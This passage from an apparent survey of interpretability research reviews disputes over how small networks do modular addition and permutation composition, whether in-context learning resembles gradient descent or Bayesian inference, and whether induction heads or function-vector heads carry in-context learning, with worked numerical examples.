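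They also found that some neurons in networks with learned attention contain an extra wave that depends on a + b, as the Clock predicts. They attribute this wave to attention acting as a weak non-linear layer. The evidence therefore supports a mostly Pizza-like method in both designs, with learned attention adding something Clock-like. Removing the extra wave and retesting the network would show how much it matters.

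*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a network that multiplies modulo a prime does so by adding exponents. This works because multiplying powers of the same number only requires adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, or 5. Earlier analyses had found nearly all frequencies in use, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. The paper attributes this result to analysing the network with waves suited to addition. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network uses only a few frequencies, as in addition.

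### Matrices or cosets?

The other dispute began with an attempt to extend the Clock to tasks beyond modular addition. A group is a set of actions in which any two combine into another action in the set, and every action has one that undoes it. The turns of a clock hand form a group, and so do the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. A network trained on the second group receives two rearrangements and must output the result of doing one after the other. There are 14,400 possible pairs, and unlike in addition, the order can change the result.

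Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks solve such tasks with representations. A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix to each action so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined action. For the turns of a clock hand, the matrices consist of sines and cosines, and the method becomes the Clock algorithm. The rearrangements of five objects have several basic representations. The sign representation uses single numbers, 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number, while the standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices.

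According to this account, the network turns both inputs into matrices and multiplies them. For each possible answer, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes that answer and adds up the diagonal entries. In the standard representation, this sum is the number of the five objects that end up in their original place, minus one. The correct answer scores 4 because undoing it puts all five objects back, while a wrong answer scores at most 2.

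Chughtai and colleagues examined a network with 128 hidden neurons in detail. The scores from the sign and standard representations together explained 84.8% of the variance in its 120 logits. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the product's matrix in the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. This part made up only about 11% of the variance in the neurons concerned, yet removing the rest made no difference. A network can therefore depend entirely on a small component of its neurons' activity, which is a reason not to dismiss the Clock-like wave in the addition networks.

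Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same architecture and task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but came to a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They argued that the neurons instead sort rearrangements into cosets.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside the full one, such as the 24 rearrangements that leave the object in position 1 where it is. Its cosets are equal-sized sets that together make up the whole group. One coset consists of the 24 rearrangements that move the object in position 5 to position 1.

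Stander and colleagues gave an example of a neuron that detects this coset. The first rearrangement moves the object in position 5 to some position k, and the second takes the object in some position m to position 1. The combined rearrangement moves the object from 5 to 1 only if k and m are the same. The neuron adds two values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if k is this position | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
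| Value if m is this position | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The values cancel exactly when k equals m. If k is 4 and m is 2, the sum is 4, the neuron fires, and the network can rule out every answer that moves the object from 5 to 1. If k is 2 and m is 4, the sum is −4, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Together, the 25 combinations of starting and final positions identify any rearrangement.

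### Evidence that fits both accounts

The logits couldn't distinguish the coset account from the representation account because both relate an answer's score to the number of objects that it and the correct answer put in the same position. The score depends on that number under the coset account and equals that number minus one under the representation account. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this correspondence and argued that most of the evidence from Chughtai and colleagues fits the coset account equally well.

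They also reported results that the representation account does not predict. In 128 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects and 100 trained on six, more than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them. In 126 of the 128 networks for five objects, removing the neurons that lacked this property did not change accuracy.

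Stander and colleagues altered the networks to test specific predictions. Swapping the weights for the two inputs reduced accuracy to about 1%, and reversing the sign of only one input's values reduced it to zero. Reversing both signs had no effect, because two values that cancel still cancel when both change sign. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss. This fits the account well, since each neuron would then fire whenever the two values fail to cancel, and wouldn't need to be paired with another.

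Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. Passing these tests was therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have refuted it. Some results are easy to explain without cosets. For example, swapping the inputs should harm any network that treats the first and second rearrangements differently, as a network must when the order matters.

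### A set of points behind both accounts

Wu and colleagues thought that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not shown how ReLUs could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had not explained why the neurons take their particular values. Many other values would also cancel in the right cases without producing a network that works well.

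The merged account is easiest to picture with four objects. Each of their 24 rearrangements corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron that moves its corners in the same way. A neuron's value is how far one corner ends up along a fixed direction. The corner can end up in only four places, so the neuron can take only four values. For five objects, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and the neuron takes five values, like those in the table above.

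Both earlier observations follow from this. All rearrangements that send the corner to the same place form a coset, so the neuron is constant on cosets. Its value is also a weighted sum of the entries in the rearrangement's matrix, which is the pattern Chughtai and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that a neuron's response to one input must have this form if the response has both properties.

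They also found how the neurons combine. A complete set has at least one neuron for every pair of corners, with one corner for each input, and all its neurons measure along the same direction. The correct answer then wins by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs.

The merged account also explains a result that Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. In 50 training runs, networks learned the standard representation much more often than a variant that multiplies each matrix by the sign of its permutation, although both use 4 × 4 matrices. The standard representation needs five points and therefore 25 neurons, while the variant needs ten points and therefore 100 of the networks' 128 neurons. Across all the representations of this group, networks more often learn the ones that need fewer points. Wu and colleagues already knew the frequencies, so this was not a prediction, but they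 had not designed the account to fit them.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

To compare the accounts on equal terms, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method Gross and colleagues developed in 2024. The idea is that anyone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. The proof comes from a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation of them, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. This bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong.

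The program first builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin between its correct logit and the next highest. Under the merged account, this margin is the same for every pair of inputs, so one run is enough. The program then calculates how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones. If the margin is 10 and the differences could reduce it by at most 6, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by 12, the program can't count that input as correct, though the real network may well get it right.

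Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects and applied the method to each of them:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |
| Merged account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Merged account, the 55 networks that met its assumptions | 91.7% | not given |

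The merged account's figure was 50.4% because it guaranteed nearly 100% for about half of the networks and nothing for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks lacked the structure the account describes. In some, the neurons did not all measure along the same direction, and in others, some pairs of corners had no neuron. The networks without a common direction also tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, so training had probably left them with a poorer solution.

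The 91.7% deserves some caution, because Wu and colleagues identified the two kinds of exception after seeing where the proofs failed. But they defined both kinds by the structure of the weights, not by the result of the proof. The average of 50.4% involves no such selection and is enough to show that the merged account captures the workings of many of these networks.

The coset account's 0% is harder to interpret. To guarantee anything, the program has to assume the worst case wherever an explanation leaves something unspecified, and the coset account leaves a lot unspecified. Wu and colleagues also had to translate the account into a program themselves, and they acknowledged that some of their worst-case assumptions might have been stronger than necessary. A failed proof can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is correct but incomplete, or that someone could write a better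 proof. The coset account seems to be correct but incomplete, since the merged account keeps the cosets and adds what was missing.

An intervention can show that an explanation is wrong, but passing the test may be only weak evidence that the explanation is right. A tight guarantee from a compact proof is strong evidence that an explanation captures what matters, although another explanation might support an equally good guarantee.

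### What moved the two disputes

Both disputes advanced because researchers could examine the same networks. Zhong and colleagues had published their trained models, so nobody could attribute the disc to a difference in training. Stander and colleagues had copied the set-up of Chughtai and colleagues, so the two groups' disagreement had to be about interpretation.

The two sides were also on good terms. Stander and colleagues thanked Chughtai for helpful discussions, and thanked Nanda, who co-wrote both the Clock and the representation papers, for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

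Finer descriptions did more than additional evidence of the same kind to show which account was right about a given network. Chughtai and colleagues had shown which representation each neuron used, but the points became visible only when Wu and colleagues asked which combination of matrix entries each neuron used. Similarly, the disc appears only when one looks at all the neurons with the same frequency together. The abstract template of McCracken and colleagues was a coarser description and helped less.

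Only the dispute about rearrangements has had a common quantitative test. In the dispute about addition, each side has relied mainly on measurements it designed, and the outcome depends on which measurements one considers decisive. A common test may be possible, because Yip and colleagues have already used their integral to prove limits on the errors of addition networks. The same kind of proof for the published Clock model could show whether the disc alone accounts for the model's accuracy or whether the proof must also include the extra wave.

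The merged account has not fully replaced the earlier ones in later work. In 2025, McCracken and colleagues still described Stander and colleagues' work as refuting the claim that representations are universal, and they conjectured that networks trained on any group use cosets or approximate cosets. Wu and colleagues had been more cautious, claiming to understand only about half of their 100 networks, all trained on a single group.

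## Comparing behaviour with known learning algorithms: is in-context learning gradient descent or Bayesian inference?

The networks that learned to add or to combine permutations were small enough for researchers to work out from the weights how they worked. Large language models are too big for this, so in many studies of in-context learning, researchers instead give a model and a known learning algorithm the same examples and check whether their predictions agree. The two main candidates for the algorithm are Bayesian inference and gradient descent.

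### Inferring a hidden concept

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible explanation, and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Xie and colleagues applied this idea to prompts. In their example, a prompt tells GPT-3 that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3 considers "Polish" the most probable next word. Biographies usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model that predicts such text well has to infer what kind of document it is reading. With a finite set of concepts, its prediction is a weighted average:

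p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

As examples accumulate, the weight shifts to the concept they share. Suppose each example is four times as probable under the right concept as under its only rival. If the odds start even, five examples raise them to 1,024 to 1.

But prompts don't look like training text. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps could favour the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still becomes optimal with enough examples, as long as each example provides more information about the concept than the jumps take away. If every jump favoured the wrong concept by two to one, reaching the same odds would take ten examples instead of five.

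The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that the text comes from hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with unobserved states. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof therefore doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. Xie and colleagues also trained networks on artificial text of this kind. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network without attention layers, learned in context, so attention is not necessary for in-context learning, at least on this data.

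### Several answers to one prompt

To compare algorithms, researchers need a task for which they can calculate each algorithm's answer. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) used linear regression with 20 inputs. With one input, a prompt might contain the (x, y) pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to predict y at x = 3. The algorithms below all assume that y = wx, with an unknown slope w.

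Gradient descent can start from w = 0 and reduce half the sum of the squared errors, ½ Σ(wxᵢ − yᵢ)². The gradient at w = 0 is −Σxᵢyᵢ, or −(2 + 8) = −10. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore moves w to 1, which predicts y = 3 for x = 3.

An attention layer can compute the same answer. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so the weight on each example is just the product of its key and the query. If the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ and the query is the new input x, the layer's output, scaled by 0.1, is

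0.1 · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x) = 0.1 · (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3

This matches the gradient step for any examples, because both procedures add up the same products. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) gave this construction for inputs and outputs of any dimension in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) gave a more complicated construction, which needs several layers for each step, in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*.

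A Bayesian estimate needs a prior. If the slope has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise in y also has variance 1, the best estimate is

w = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + 1) = 10/6

Statisticians also call this ridge regression. Least squares, which finds the line with the smallest squared error, leaves out the added 1.

| Method | Slope | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1 | 3 |
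| Two gradient steps | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Three gradient steps | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| Bayesian estimate | 1.67 | 5 |
| Least squares | 2 | 6 |

One prompt is not enough to tell these methods apart, because a single gradient step with a rate of 1/6 would also predict 5. But the rate has to stay the same across prompts. If the prompt contains only the pair (1, 2), a step at that rate predicts 1, while the Bayesian estimate predicts 3.

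The methods also become harder to distinguish as examples accumulate. If the prompt repeats the two pairs ten times, the Bayesian prediction rises to 5.88, and gradient descent with enough small steps approaches 6. Prompts with few or noisy examples therefore distinguish the methods best.

A model could also fit both accounts, since *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats gradient descent as a way to approximate the Bayesian answer. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) suggests why a transformer might use gradient descent. Attention readily multiplies and adds, but the exact formulas also require division, which gradient descent replaces with repeated multiplication and addition.

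### Does training find the construction?

The construction proves that attention can implement a gradient step. It doesn't show that training leads even a small network to do so, let alone that a large language model does.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks with ten inputs and ten examples, drawing a new random function for each task. On 10,000 further tasks, the layer's predictions almost perfectly matched those of one gradient step with the best learning rate. Its weights also matched those constructed to perform that step, and after a simple rescaling, the researchers could average the two sets without changing the loss. When they made the inputs larger than in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way.

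Matching weights are much better evidence than matching predictions, but a single linear layer could have learned few other solutions. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that such a layer can do no better on this kind of task than one step of gradient descent. Successful training should therefore find that solution, even if a less restricted network would learn a different one.

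Deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step, to correct for the loss being steeper in some directions than in others. For a five-layer network, they had to tune ten values, two per layer. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but the researchers could no longer average the two sets of weights without raising the loss. The evidence for deeper networks therefore comes mainly from comparing their behaviour with that of an algorithm adjusted to fit them.

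Akyürek and colleagues found that as they made their networks deeper, the predictions changed from those of a single gradient step to those of ridge regression and then least squares. This doesn't contradict the other result, since enough steps of a good gradient method end up close to least squares. The two groups disagree about how the network computes its predictions, and comparing the predictions alone can't settle that disagreement.

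Adversarial inputs are a harder test than ordinary prompts. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a 2024 study of adversarial attacks on in-context regression. The attacks transferred poorly between transformers and classical learning algorithms, and also between transformers trained from different random starts. If a transformer ran one of those algorithms exactly, an attack on either should work on the other. A transformer can therefore closely match an algorithm on ordinary prompts but differ greatly from it on other inputs.

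### Bayesian with which prior?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues varied how many different tasks a transformer saw in training. Each task was a linear function of eight inputs with noisy outputs, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples. They compared the transformer with two Bayesian predictors. The first, a memorizing predictor, has a prior that contains only the training tasks, which makes it the best possible predictor for those tasks. The second, ridge regression, has a prior that covers every linear function.

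The choice of prior can change the answer a great deal. Suppose the training tasks in the one-input example had only the slopes 1 and 4. Slope 1 fits the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) much better than slope 4 does, so the memorizing predictor gives it nearly all the weight and predicts about 3. One gradient step happens to give the same prediction, although the two methods are otherwise unrelated.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor and failed on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then gave it more training sequences for each task and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. The extra data brought the transformer closer to the memorizing predictor below the threshold and closer to ridge regression above it. Above the threshold, the transformer solved new tasks almost optimally, even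 though the memorizing predictor would have had a lower training loss.

Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour non-Bayesian, but that holds only if the prior is the set of training tasks. The same predictions are Bayesian under the broader prior. Their result therefore rules out the simplest Bayesian account, in which the prior contains only the tasks seen in training. Defenders of a broader version have to explain why a network would learn a prior that raises its training loss. One clue is that stronger weight decay lowered the threshold and larger networks raised it. A network seems to switch to the general solution with fewer training tasks when it has less capacity to memorize or a stronger penalty on its weights.

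### Finetuning and pretrained language models

Researchers trained all these networks on the same kind of prompt they later tested them on, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the small-network results show only what a transformer can do with suitable weights.

Dai and colleagues had offered direct evidence from language models. They compared how a model's attention outputs changed when demonstrations were added to the prompt and when the model was finetuned on the same demonstrations. The two changes pointed in similar directions. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and added an untrained model as a control. An untrained model can't learn in context,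 so any similarity between its two changes must have another source.

Deutch and colleagues concluded that untrained models do at least as well as trained ones. That holds for the attention outputs, where the average cosine similarity over five datasets was 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model. But when they compared the changes in the attention weights, the trained model scored higher, averaging 0.22 against the untrained model's 0.15.

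They also found a flaw in the original measure, which rescaled each output to the same length before calculating how it had changed. This leaves part of the original output in both changes and makes them look more alike. Two unrelated random changes, each √3 times as long as the original output, would get a similarity of 0.25.

Another difference is that ordinary finetuning adjusts each layer using gradients from the layers above it, whereas in a forward pass a layer receives information only from the layers below. Deutch and colleagues devised a version of gradient descent that follows this order. The average similarity over six datasets rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention weights, but both remained low.

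Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved an exact equivalence for a transformer block, in which an attention layer feeds a small network called an MLP. Running the block with a prompt gives the same output as running it without the prompt but with slightly different MLP weights. If the prompt changes the MLP's input from a to a + δ, the same change in the first layer's output comes from replacing its weights W with

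W + (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This is true of any δ, even in an untrained network. It justifies describing a prompt as a temporary change to the weights, but it doesn't show that the change follows a gradient or improves the model's answers.

Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with finetuning in the language model LLaMA-7B. They took up to eight demonstrations from each of four text datasets and either put them in the prompt or finetuned the model on them. With eight demonstrations, finetuning reached an accuracy of 36% to 49%. It needed 512 to reach 65% to 75%, which was comparable to in-context learning with far fewer.

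They also compared the ten most probable next tokens. The lists from prompting and finetuning overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. This is weaker evidence that prompting and finetuning differ, because the lists from models finetuned with different settings also overlapped little.

Together, the two studies make it unlikely that in-context learning is equivalent to finetuning the whole model. They provide less evidence about the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, in which gradient descent updates a much smaller model that exists only in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to test this construction by finetuning part of one layer, but acknowledged that they couldn't search every possible part. They also objected that the construction needs key and query matrices in which over 99.99% of the entries are zero, unlike LLaMA's.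 But a network can carry out the same computation with quite different matrices, as long as certain products of them stay the same.

Shen and colleagues' last argument was that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples, whereas gradient descent on the whole set doesn't, because it averages over them. LLaMA's predictions varied across ten orderings of the same eight demonstrations, and they varied more than they did after finetuning with two optimizers that can depend on order. The objection applies equally to the simple Bayesian account, because the Bayesian estimate in the worked example doesn't depend on the order of the pairs either.

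### A consistency test for Bayesian prediction

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, chose the martingale property as a requirement that any Bayesian predictor must meet, whatever its prior, if the order of the data doesn't matter. The property means that a predictor can't learn anything, on average, from data it generated itself.

Suppose a coin has landed heads twice in three tosses. A Bayesian who initially considered every bias equally likely gives the next toss a 60% chance of heads. Seeing that toss land heads would raise the estimate for the following toss to 4/6, and seeing tails would lower it to 3/6. Weighted by the 60% chance of heads and 40% chance of tails, the average of these two estimates is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6, which is still 60%.

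Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2, Mistral and four GPT models a series of observations, let them generate more, and checked whether their predictions drifted more than a Bayesian's would. With 50 observed coin tosses and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. With 100 generated tosses, more models drifted outside it. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a task that described patients' symptoms and diseases in ordinary words.

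Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Their results do seem to rule out exact Bayesian inference on such data for these models, but an approximate version is harder to exclude because small deviations accumulate over long sequences. A model with a 1% chance of straying from Bayesian prediction at each step has a 22% chance of straying at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. They recognized this problem, so they relied mostly on short sequences.

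The test also assumes that the model treats the order of the data as irrelevant, but order matters very much in ordinary text. A Bayesian learner whose prior came from such text might reasonably expect the pattern in a long series of coin tosses to change at some point, and would then fail the test. Xie and colleagues' account allows for order to matter. Their hidden Markov models generate text in which it does, and the networks they trained on that text were sensitive to the order of examples.

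Later studies tested how language models update their beliefs about stated propositions. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared pretrained models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones followed Bayes' theorem more closely. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) found that language models still generally violate it. The two findings can both be right, because the earlier study measured a trend, not whether any model fully followed the theorem. Neither study directly tests whether a model infers a task from demonstrations, as Xie and colleagues proposed.

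### Strategies that change during training

Raventós and colleagues had found that one network design could behave like two different algorithms, depending on its training data. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) asked what determines which algorithm a network behaves like. They trained transformers on three kinds of task: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression and classification. For each, they compared the model's predictions with those of a memorizing predictor and a generalizing one, as Raventós and colleagues had done.

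The models memorized when trained on few tasks and generalized when trained on many. With an intermediate number of tasks, they generalized at first and then switched to memorizing as training continued. Researchers call this transient generalization, and it is roughly the reverse of grokking.

Wurgaft and colleagues explained the pattern as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorizing fits the training data better but requires a more complex solution. Early in training, the difference in complexity matters more, so the model uses the simpler solution. The advantage in accuracy grows as the model sees more data and can eventually outweigh the added complexity. Suppose memorizing lowers the loss by 0.01 units per example and adds 100 units of complexity. It then takes over after 10,000 examples. If doubling the number of tasks doubles the added complexity and halves the reduction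 in loss, the switch comes after 40,000 examples, four times as late. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that the delay would grow faster than the number of tasks, and their experiments confirmed it.

Their full model has three adjustable parameters and treats a network's prediction as a weighted average of the two predictors. It predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions they had not used to fit the parameters. This is a harder test than matching the outputs of one fully trained network. The model also offers an explanation for why a network would adopt a prior that raises its training loss.

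This success isn't evidence against gradient descent, however. In regression, the generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which a network could approximate through gradient steps. Wurgaft and colleagues didn't examine the weights, so their account describes what a network computes and why, but not how it does so.

Other experiments suggest that networks use more than two strategies. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained networks on random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. It compared them with four predictors. Each predictor either recognized a known training process or estimated a new one, and did so from either single states or pairs of neighbouring states. The training loss levelled off near the loss of one predictor before dropping to that of another. When there were few training processes, the network first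 recognized them by how often each state occurred, and later by which states followed each other.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied a task that a network could solve either from the prompt or from what it had stored in its weights. In-context learning appeared and then gave way to a hybrid strategy rather than pure memorization. The hybrid relied on stored knowledge but still used the prompt to constrain the answer. The two strategies competed, but they also helped each other develop, so in-context learning could emerge even though the hybrid eventually replaced it. Because the network's strategy changes during training, a researcher who tests it at two points could find good evidence for two different accounts.

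## Disabling attention heads: which components carry in-context learning?

Comparing a model's predictions with those of gradient descent or Bayesian inference shows, at best, what the model computes. To find out which parts of the model perform the computation, researchers disable attention heads and measure which abilities it loses. The main candidates are induction heads, which copy from earlier text, and the heads that produce function vectors.

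### How an induction head completes a pattern

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses an example from the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter". A head in an early layer copies information from each token to the next. If each word is one token, the vector at "Dursley" therefore records that "Mrs" came before it. When the model reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head in a later layer uses this record to attend to "Dursley" and raises the logit for "Dursley".

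Here the rule gives the wrong answer, because the next word is "Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that a model got worse at predicting this word, and better at predicting repeated phrases, during the stage of training when induction heads form.

They defined induction heads by behaviour, not by this mechanism, and identified them by whether they copy a repeated sequence of random tokens.

### Strong evidence in small models, weaker in large ones

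Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters, measuring in-context learning as the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Early in training, this measure rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (natural-log units), which means that the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed at the same time. Standard one-layer models never learned much in context, and they can't form induction heads, because these need a head in an earlier layer to prepare information for them.

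Both changes could have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine its layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each key also included part of the previous token's key:

k′ⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1. This lets a single layer form an induction head. One-layer models with this change did learn in context, and two-layer models learned earlier than usual.

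Their strongest evidence came from disabling heads one at a time. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not run this test on their large models, so the case there rests on weaker evidence:

| Argument | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlational | Correlational, from about 15 snapshots per model |
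| Making induction heads easier to form brings in-context learning forward | Causal, but indirect | Not tested |
| Disabling induction heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Not tested |
| Induction heads also perform more abstract tasks | Not used | A few examples |
| The weights explain how the heads work | Shown in models without MLPs | Inferred |
| Small and large models develop similarly | Not applicable | Analogy |

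The examples of abstract behaviour came from a 40-layer model. In a text that repeated a sentence in English, French and German, one of its induction heads attended to the word that needed translating next. Olsson and colleagues proposed that large models use "fuzzy" induction, which matches similar items as well as identical ones. They called their evidence for this "preliminary and indirect".

### Moving a task into another prompt

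Todd, Li and colleagues looked for the heads that carry information about a task, such as giving a word's opposite, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They averaged each head's output at the end of prompts with ten examples. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples to hide the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the earlier prompts. If the correct answer became more probable, that head carried information about the task.

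In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, Todd and colleagues selected the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. They summed these heads' average outputs on antonym prompts to get the antonym function vector. They then added such vectors to the model's hidden state at the last token of prompts without examples, about a third of the way through the layers. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures include only questions the models could answer when given ten examples.

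The antonym vector can't be the difference between a word and its opposite. If adding a vector v turned "big" into "small" and "small" back into "big", adding it twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero. Function vectors had almost no effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they trigger a computation in the layers after them.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, moved the whole running vector instead of the output of selected heads. They took it from the end of a prompt with examples and an unrelated query and pasted it into a prompt with only the real query. This preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, compared with 10% to 20% without the vector. When the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet but the vector came from a capitalization task, the model capitalized the letter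 77% of the time.

These experiments show that a vector can trigger a task, but not that the model needs the particular heads that Todd and colleagues identified.

### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested induction heads and function-vector heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. For the induction score, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that induction would copy. For the function-vector score, they used the replacement test from Todd and colleagues. They counted the top 2% of heads on each score as heads of that kind.

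In seven models, no head was both an induction head and a function-vector head, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Todd and colleagues had already noticed that three of their ten function-vector heads in GPT-J behaved like induction heads on random text.

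Yin and Steinhardt disabled 1% to 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the models on 19 tasks they had not used to score the heads. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads still reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads, as *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) had found.

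They then controlled for heads that score high on both measures. When they disabled induction heads, they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

This is good evidence that large models can do these tasks without the heads that only copy. It is weaker evidence that induction plays no part, because the heads left intact might contribute through induction as well as through function vectors. The comparison also favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on answers to such tasks but selected induction heads for their attention to random tokens. That advantage remains even though the final test used new tasks.

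The Pythia models also come with snapshots from training, and Yin and Steinhardt examined eight per model. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had scored high on induction earlier in training, but no head changed in the other direction. Accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did, so something other than function-vector heads must have supported it at first.

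Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction heads might be an early version of function-vector heads, which work better and so replace them. Alternatively, some heads might combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores would fall as their attention was split between the two. Yin and Steinhardt favoured the first explanation, because ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still impaired in-context learning. But it doesn't account for function-vector heads that never scored high on induction.

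### Accuracy on tasks or falling loss?

Yin and Steinhardt attributed most of their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues to the choice of measure. When they measured the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens instead of accuracy on tasks, the result reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads reduced this fall more than disabling function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed with size. In the smallest models, disabling either kind had no more effect than disabling random heads. This is surprising because Olsson and colleagues found their clearest effects in small models, but the two groups used different models and ablation methods.

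The fall in loss is an awkward measure because it can grow even when a model's predictions get worse. If a model's loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the fall is 0.4. If disabling a head raises these losses to 3.3 and 2.8, the fall grows to 0.5. Olsson and colleagues observed something similar in their small models without MLPs, where disabling most of the other heads increased the fall. The fall was also about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, so it misses much of what larger models gain.

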